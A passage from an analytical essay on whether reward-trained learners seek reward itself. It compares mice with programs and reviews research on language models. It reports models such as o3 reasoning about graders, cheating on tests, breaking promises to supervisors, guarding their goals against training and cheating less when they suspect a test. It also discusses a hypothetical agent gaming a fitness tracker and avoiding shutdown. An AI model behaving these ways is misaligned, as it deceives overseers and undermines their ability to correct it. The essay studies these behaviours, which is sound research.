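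Whether a learner seeks reward also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The clearest case is a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction. In his essay, Turner concedes this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, but doubts that real training produces anything like it.

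### Programs that learned a different goal

Early experiments on goal misgeneralisation in game-playing programs supported Turner's view. Langosco and colleagues, whose programs ran past the coin, also rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the experimenters made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the program kept collecting keys it could never use.

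In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues found that a program had kept its skills but used them to pursue something that used to accompany reward. The program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that did so. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following it and losing reward, although its input included the reward it was getting. A learner that wanted reward and understood its situation would have stopped following the partner.

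These programs were too simple to test whether the argument holds for capable learners, because nothing suggests that they could work out how their scores were produced.

### Language models that think about their graders

Language models trained by reward can come to seek it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined OpenAI's o3 during a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. As training continued, the model's written reasoning referred more often to how its answer might be scored or monitored, even when the task didn't mention this. In one example it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". It also searched its files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase in such remarks, since in one test they became more common while the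 reasoning stayed about the same length.

Later safety training reduced the model's reasoning about graders much more in some tests than in others. In an impossible coding task, the share of attempts with such reasoning fell only from 62% to 58%. In a test that pressed the model to falsify logs, it fell from 55% to 3%, and misbehaviour fell from 95% of attempts to under 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

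A learner can also think about a grader without aiming to please it, just as a student may wonder what the examiner wants and still write what they believe.

### Changing what a model believes about reward

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much more often the first copy used single quotation marks than the second.

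The grader and the users must have opposing preferences. In early trials, the researchers specified only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please users.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of o3's training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

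Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
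|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief made the model behave well for a doubtful reason.

This is the best evidence so far for the motive claim in a machine. The models learned the grader's new preferences from documents and had not been rewarded for following them. They were therefore acting on information about reward, as the rat would if someone could tell it about the lever, rather than repeating actions that had been rewarded.

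Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one point of coding style, this training raised the gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This fits the impression Redwood's researchers already had that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward more readily.

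But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for a training course, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result might only mean the documents had not worked. Still, reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking in some models and not in others, depending on how long training lasts and how often the grader can be fooled.

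Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal.

### Models that consider how training will change them

A learner that understands how it is trained might use that knowledge to resist the training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The model sometimes chooses an action partly based on what kind of agent it wants to become. Turner's robot reasons this way about the button, and a person reasons this way about a first dose of heroin.

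In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could reason the same way and behave well in training so that training would not change those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit of protecting goals developed from reasoning about graders and reward. If so, an interest in reward may lead a model to develop other aims.

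### Observations that would separate the two

The table shows four ways to tell a learner that seeks reward from one that seeks what used to accompany it.

| Situation | A learner that seeks reward | A learner that seeks what accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| It can have the reward or complete the task, but not both | Takes the reward | Completes the task |
| It hears of a new source of reward that it has never tried | Goes to it | Ignores it |
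| It learns that the grader now rewards the opposite | Switches at once | Carries on until new rewards retrain it |
| It can block a reward that would change its aims | Leaves the reward alone | May block it |

In the o3 experiments, the late model switched its behaviour when the grader rewarded something different. Evidence from the other situations is thinner. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, then let it edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in well under 1% of trials, which suggests little tendency to seek a higher reward value for its own sake. But a model might also leave the code alone because it expects someone to notice.

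In most of these tests, a model that pleases graders to protect another goal would look like a true reward-seeker, which wants high scores for their own sake. But if the first model became convinced that scores could no longer affect it, it should stop pursuing them, while a true reward-seeker would continue.

Every such test is harder to interpret if the model suspects that it is being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to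 53%. Fable 5.2 may have expected a penalty for cheating, or it may have read the line as a hint that shortcuts would spoil the measurement. A researcher could test these explanations by changing what the model believes the benchmark rewards and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

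## When comparing animals with machines explains, and when it exaggerates

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight mice and several programs cross an arena to reach a reward before a robot caught them. The mice and the main program succeeded about equally often, but they moved so differently that the researchers concluded the program lacked a self-preservation instinct. Few experiments test an animal and a machine on the same task. The result depends heavily on how the mice and the program differed before the task began.

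### Mice, programs and a robot predator

The arena was a hexagon about 2.75 metres across, with obstacles to hide behind. The experimenters restricted the mice's water beforehand, so the mice had a reason to cross the arena to drink. The robot chased any mouse it could see and otherwise drove to a random spot outside its view. A mouse that came within 27.5 centimetres of the robot counted as caught and got a blast of air.

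The simulated arena had the same layout as the real one, and the simulated mouse and robot moved at speeds scaled to the real ones. The program received information about the robot only when the robot was in view. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for an air blast. The main program, TD-MPC2, is model-based, but it plans only a short way ahead and relies on learned value estimates for anything later.

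The mice and the program reached the goal uncaught at similar rates, in 86% and about 80% of runs, but they behaved differently. The mice visited 77% of the arena and the program 21.3%. The mice kept close to the walls in about 70% of their runs, and the program did so in none. Mice often paused near the entrance when they could not see the robot, while the program set off directly. A mouse avoided the robot after a single air blast, but the program usually needed several.

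Han and colleagues then tried to make the program behave more like a mouse. Whenever it learned from a stored record of being caught, they made the penalty 200 times larger. With this change, the program took more varied routes and stayed closer to the walls, but it still did not wait at the entrance.

To encourage waiting, they changed the target that the program's value estimates move towards. In simplified form, the new target was

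r + γ(V(next) − k × variance)

Here the variance is the spread in value among the actions available in the next state, and k sets how much it counts. If two actions are both worth 0.8, the variance is 0. If they are worth 0.9 and −0.5, the variance is 0.49, and a k of 0.5 lowers the state's value by about 0.25. The spread is widest where a wrong move would have serious consequences, such as near the robot, so the program learns to avoid those places. An existing method that penalised every surprising event did not produce waiting, and Han and colleagues think this is because it also discouraged surprising escapes from danger.

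| | Mice | Original program | Modified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a pause near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The rise in overlap is weaker evidence of a resemblance than it looks. The measure records whether the mice and the program went to the same places, not how often. It may be the share of all visited places that both visited. If so, a program that covers 21% of the arena cannot score above 28% against mice that cover 77%, even if it goes only where the mice go, while a program that wandered everywhere would score 77%. The pauses and the length of the runs are better evidence, although Han and colleagues designed the changes to produce this kind of cautious behaviour.

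Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4, by now an old language model, control the simulated mouse. At each step it received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, with no hints about strategy. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" but walked in without pausing, and dodged the robot only after seeing it. Han and colleagues suggest that the model lacks something like anxiety or fear, but they ran few trials because of the cost. Language models' choices in bandit tasks also vary a great deal with the wording of the prompt, so results from one neutral prompt are weak evidence about what such models can do.

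### An instinct or a small penalty

In a summary for general readers, *Of Mice and Machines* attributes the difference between animals and AI systems to the systems' lack of "the self-preservation instincts that evolution has built into living creatures". The paper itself adds that animals evolved in environments where some mistakes are fatal, whereas a program can always be run again. This is true, but the program's reward explains much of its behaviour without reference to instinct.

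The program received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. Han and colleagues chose equal amounts because water and a puff of air are both mild stimuli. For a mouse, though, the puff comes from a large object that has been chasing it, and mice descend from animals that survived such chases. The mice behaved as if capture were much worse than a puff of air, whereas the program's behaviour reflected only the −1 penalty.

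The program's speed was also worth more than the paper's phrase "marginal efficiency gains" implies, since its runs took half as many steps. If every failed run ends in capture and a cautious program could match the mice's results, then without discounting the fast strategy earns 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 per run and the cautious one earns 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. But the cautious program takes 14 steps to reach its reward instead of 7. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the fast strategy is worth 0.60 × 0.95⁷ = 0.42 and the cautious one 0.72 × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.35. With γ at 0.99, the cautious strategy is worth more, at 0.63 to 0.56. The two strategies are worth the same when γ is about 0.974, so whether the program was reckless depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with fear.

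With a penalty of 200, the same success rates give −39.2 for the fast strategy and −27.1 for the cautious one, so caution is better whatever the discount factor. The original program could therefore have been capable of caution, but with a penalty too small to favour it. This is consistent with the program moving towards the walls when the penalty rose.

But the penalty alone did not make the program wait. Waiting may not have been worthwhile in the simulation, or the program may have failed to learn that a short wait could reveal where the robot was. Experimenters could test this by making the original program pause as often as the mice do and checking whether it gets more of its own reward. If it did, its failure to pause would be a real weakness in learning.

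### Rules for a fair comparison

Psychologists who compare infants, apes and adults usually separate what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends doing the same when comparing humans with machines. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they do know something about gravity, and they may drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

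Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people with machines:

1. Give the machine human limitations.
2. Give people the machine's limitations.
3. Where neither is possible, adapt the task to each.

The first rule helped to explain why some image-recognition programs mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture too small for people to see. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool programs that viewed them through a model of the human retina. These changes made the cat look rather like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly. Part of the original difference between people and programs therefore came from the eye rather than from how they interpret what they see.

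An experiment by Zhou and Firestone applied the second rule. Programs had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Nobody asked to describe that pattern would call it a crossword puzzle, but the programs could answer only from a fixed list. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

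Firestone illustrates the third rule with rewards. Experimenters give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because rats don't value money. Han and colleagues' reward of −1 for an air blast looks like an attempt to do the same, but nobody had measured how bad the blast was for a mouse.

A fairer trial would first measure how mice weigh water against danger. The experimenters could offer each mouse a little water behind a safe door and more behind a guarded one, then set the program's penalty by how much extra water it takes for the mouse to accept the risk. The mice would still have an inherited fear that the program lacked. To address this, the experimenters could also search for a good reward function, as Singh and colleagues did with hunger and thirst, by testing candidates over many simulated lifetimes that end at the first capture.

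A mouse feels its way along a wall with its whiskers and tires as it runs, but the simulation matched only average speeds. The mouse and the program may also be at different stages of learning, because a program that has finished training no longer needs to explore, while a mouse may still be learning the arena. People could play the simulation for points, winning one at the goal and losing one for each capture. If they also took the short route, the scoring could explain their choice, and it would not show that people lack an instinct for self-preservation.

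An experimenter who keeps adjusting a program until it behaves like a mouse will probably succeed eventually, so the match is weak evidence that the program and the mouse work alike. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem because they changed the program's eye and did not train it on human answers. Han and colleagues changed the reward and the learning rule to get mouse-like movement. Their changes would be more convincing as an explanation of mice if the same settings predicted how mice behave in a different arena.

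A fair test can also confirm a difference between animals and machines. The modified program still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. Han and colleagues attribute this difference to rodents' innate tendency to follow walls. The mice kept to the walls even after they had mastered the task. Like Hershberger's chicks, which ran after food that retreated from them, the mice seem to have had a response that changed only slowly with experience.

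### Judging machines by an idealised standard

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, identifies a different source of unfairness, which he calls anthropofabulation: judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. This bias has affected research on apes. In some studies, researchers tested children on a parent's lap with another human, but tested chimpanzees behind a plastic screen with a stranger of another species. They then attributed the chimpanzees' lower scores to weaker cognitive abilities.

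Buckner argues that people hack rewards too, in reply to critics who often describe reward hacking as evidence that programs do not really understand their tasks. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* found that they gained a few experience points for building a statue, and some spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of them. The game's designers change the rewards, and nobody concludes that these players are incapable of learning. Outside games, people chase credit scores, step counts and university rankings and neglect what those numbers should measure.

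This undermines the claim that reward hacking is unique to machines, but it doesn't show that people and machines do it for the same reason. A player who spends the day on statues probably knows what the designers intended, whereas the boat-racing program could not have known. Buckner says he aims only to remove bad arguments against a deep similarity between people and neural networks, not to prove that there is one.

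Buckner also criticises the distinction between competence and performance, because researchers can disagree about what counts as the competence. In the arena, a researcher studying how well a learner plans might treat fear as a distraction and try to equalise it across the learners being compared, while one studying how animals survive would treat it as the ability in question. Han and colleagues' results suit the second purpose better, since they establish that mice have something valuable when facing danger that a simple reward leaves out. Buckner recommends giving programs more varied reward signals, including fatigue, anxiety and tissue damage.

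Observers can also be biased in the animal's favour. Han and colleagues call the mice's risk assessment "sophisticated", but nothing in the arena could hurt them much. If a program had taken twice as long to reach the goal because of a harmless puff of air, observers might well have called that a failure to learn.

Machines can also have advantages that the designers of a test for people did not have to consider. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of medical licensing exams. An exam that measures a doctor's knowledge well may still measure a program's poorly, because the program may have memorised similar questions or found a shortcut. A fair comparison therefore has to check successes as carefully as failures.

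### Lessons from the ape-language studies

Firestone uses the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky as an example of a difference that remained under a fair test. Chimpanzees cannot produce human speech sounds, so researchers in the 1970s taught Nim American Sign Language while raising him among people. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar that lets signers build new sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied recordings of the lessons and concluded that Nim had often copied his teachers.

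In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared the ape-language studies with research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers do not want. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described behaviour in terms that assumed human-like intentions. In one famous case, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have noticed some water and then a bird. The stories about litter-tearing dolphins are also anecdotes that can be explained in more than one way.

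The criticism applies most clearly to single transcripts in which a model appears to plot, because the model might be following hints in the prompt or continuing a familiar kind of story. The criticism applies less to experiments that change one possible cause and keep the rest the same, as Højmark and colleagues did with models' beliefs about graders and Vaid did with accepted cheats. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times, which was never possible with Nim.

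People who worry about AI risk also reply that an agent that deletes its logs does harm whether or not it has human-like intentions, while an ape that only seems to use language does none. One reliable example can therefore justify a precaution. But it can't show how common the behaviour is or what causes it, and a developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. An agent that misbehaves because a prompt suggested doing so may need different training from one that has learned to seek reward.

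### The argument that reward-driven AI is a fiction

Some critics think the whole comparison between reward-trained animals and dangerous machines is a mistake. Richard Loosemore made the case around 2016 in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*. He accepted that reinforcement learning works for small tasks with clear rewards. His target was the idea that it could control an entire intelligent system, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

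1. Behaviourists tried for decades to explain all human behaviour by connections that reward had strengthened.
2. They failed, because important rewards often arrive years after the actions that earned them and because a person has far too many possible actions to try at random.
3. They rescued the theory by adding other mental processes, until those processes did all the work.
4. Programs trained by reward had managed only simple tasks, and their need for computing power grows exponentially with difficulty.
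5. A superintelligent program that schemes to increase its reward is therefore a fiction, and money spent guarding against it is wasted.

Loosemore illustrates the second step with a student solving an equation in a library. The student could also sing on the table or drive home for a sandwich. He argues that it is absurd to suppose the student once tried the right method by chance and got a reward for it.

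He also forecast that learning to play Go or Atari games would take tens of thousands of processor cores, and that an artificial rat that could get by in the real world would need more than all the computing power on Earth. He predicted that cooking a meal would need all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies, and that matching Winnie the Pooh, "a bear of very little brain", would need every molecule in the universe.

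The forecast of how much computing power games would need was already too high. DeepMind's Atari program trained on a single graphics processor, and in 2019 David Wu's program KataGo reached superhuman strength at Go with fewer than 30. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists further successes of reinforcement learning, including poker, StarCraft II and a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube.

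No robot yet has all the abilities of a rat, but a robot can learn to walk with modest computing power. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used one graphics processor to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross rough ground. Training took about 20 minutes, and the learned controller also worked on a real robot. Stanford's Mobile ALOHA robot fried shrimp in 2024, but it learned by imitating people instead of from reward. Language models trained partly by reward can also solve some reasoning problems.

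The exponential argument goes wrong by assuming that a learner must stumble on the whole route again and again. Rosenberg and colleagues' mice had to make six correct decisions in a row, each among three options. If the route had required 20, a mouse choosing at random would have succeeded about once in 3.5 billion attempts. But a temporal-difference learner can store a value for each option at each of the 20 junctions, or 60 values in all. Once it has found the water, value spreads back one junction at a time.

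The difficulty returns when there are many possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways. No learner could try every action in every combination, so it has to generalise from the situations it has met to new ones. This part of Loosemore's argument still holds. The systems that disproved his forecasts combine reward with neural networks, planning or large amounts of human data. For example, AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, began with about 100,000 human proofs before it generated 100 million more by trial and error.

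Readers of the essay objected that researchers now define reinforcement learning by the problem rather than by any one method, so a program that plans or builds a model of the world still counts. Loosemore answered that these were the additions he had described, and that it made little sense to base the final decisions of such complex machinery on a single number. The dispute is partly about what "reinforcement learning" means. Loosemore is right that reinforcement learning in his narrow sense does not explain human thought, and Collins's experiments on memory and habit give his view some support. But the failure of the narrow method does not show that the broader systems are safe.

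Engineers can still use a theory that fails in psychology, because a machine doesn't have to work the way an animal does. Psychologists also did not abandon reward learning altogether. The Rescorla-Wagner rule dates from 1972, and the dopamine research came later.

Loosemore also replied that a system subtle enough to be intelligent would see that gaming its rewards was foolish, like a teenager who learns that he can't get out of a chore by redefining "trash" as whatever is in his own wastebasket. He thought it "almost trivial" to build in checks against such behaviour. Later experience counts against this, since o3 and several other capable models cheated even when they could tell that users would not want them to. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's experiments, so the problem may be solvable.

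### Learning from experience instead of human text

Today's language models may have learned from human data much of what reward could not teach them. If so, a machine that learned mainly from reward would be more like an animal than they are. Silver and Sutton want to build such machines. They argue that imitation cannot take AI far beyond human knowledge and that good human data is running out. They expect future agents to learn mostly from experience, in one continuous stream that may last for years. These agents would act in the world directly, plan with their own models of it, and get rewards from the results of their actions.

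At present, a human expert might reward a program for a cake recipe that looks good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert decides before anyone has tasted the cake. An expert may reject a good recipe because it is unfamiliar, so a program that depends on experts can't easily discover anything they undervalue. Silver and Sutton would rather base the reward on reports from people who have eaten the cake. Rewards could also come from exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's heart rate.

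The proposal has attracted attention and money. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company with reported initial funding of around $1 billion.

Silver and Sutton both argued in "Reward is enough" that one simple reward might be sufficient for intelligence, but they now accept that a useful assistant needs rewards its users can steer. They propose a neural network that turns measurements into reward according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then change over time based on how satisfied the user was. They think this could correct a bad reward before it did much damage, much as people change a target when someone games it. They add that this is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

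Byrnes objects that the agent could game every version of such a reward. It might raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the reward is steps in thousands plus hours of sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps 7 hours gives the agent 15, while a shaken tracker that counts 50,000 steps gives it 57 with the same sleep. If the user complains and the network cuts the weight on steps to a tenth, the totals become 7.8 and 12, so shaking still gives the higher reward. The same is true for any positive weight, and with a weight of zero the agent has no reason to encourage walking.

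A neural network could do more than adjust weights, and might learn to recognise a shaken tracker. Byrnes answers that the agent would then have a reason to fool the network or to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Developers usually deal with such faults by switching the program off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it. Expecting less reward if switched off would be enough to motivate such an agent, even without a fear of death. The lack of that fear in Han and colleagues' program is therefore no reason to think that a more capable program would accept being switched off.

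### Where kindness comes from

Byrnes's deeper objection is that Silver and Sutton's agents would have no reason to care about people. Suppose someone sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then get an ice cream. They learn that the queue leads to ice cream, which is useful if they want one. Byrnes thinks most people also feel some pull to do what others do, especially others they admire, because of inborn social rewards. An agent without those rewards would learn only the facts. It could understand Ahmed's wishes perfectly and still treat them only as something to plan around.

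Such an agent would probably behave well most of the time, because cooperation usually benefits it. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to infer that the agent would keep cooperating when cooperation did not benefit it. He argues that many people do keep cooperating in such cases, because they find fitting in and helping others rewarding in themselves.

Language models are a different case because pretraining teaches them to produce whatever comes next in human text, so they imitate what people write without needing any desire to. A person who watches someone skateboard will copy them only if she wants to, and may want to do the opposite if she dislikes the skateboarder. Byrnes therefore accepts a model's friendliness as some evidence that it really has friendly habits, inherited from people whose kindness depends on social rewards. An agent that learned mainly from its own experience would lack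 both the social rewards and the habits inherited from people.

Han and colleagues' experiment is a small example of the same problem. A few changes to the reward and the learning rule could not fully reproduce a mouse's caution, so a few changes seem unlikely to reproduce human kindness. Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how the brain computes social rewards, although he thinks a suitable reward function probably exists.

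Silver and Sutton point out that an agent's experience can include people, as a dog's does. Dogs do learn from living with their owners, but breeders have also selected them for friendliness over thousands of years, so the example supports Byrnes at least as much as it supports Silver and Sutton.

Byrnes's argument has weaknesses too. He treats inborn rewards as the main source of human kindness, but upbringing, habit and the long-term benefits of a good reputation may contribute more than he allows. His claim about machines is also hard to test before anyone builds such agents. Finally, developers don't have to choose between the two kinds of system, since they could start an agent on human text and then let it learn from experience, as they already do on a smaller scale.

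It is uncertain whether the inherited habits would last. Byrnes noted in 2025 that bad behaviour seemed to increase as developers used more reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues' later results for o3 suggest the same. But in a comment below his essay, Byrnes predicted that companies would correct o3's dishonesty very soon and without new ideas. Several models were still cheating in Vaid's tests in November 2026.

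A model trained on text may also acquire only part of human character. ChatGPT-4 was trained on many descriptions of caution, yet in the arena it described itself as cautious while walking straight in. Researchers could measure this gap in newer models by comparing what a model writes about a risk with what it does, both before and after reinforcement learning. If its words stayed kind or careful while its actions changed, its words would be poor evidence of which traits it had kept.
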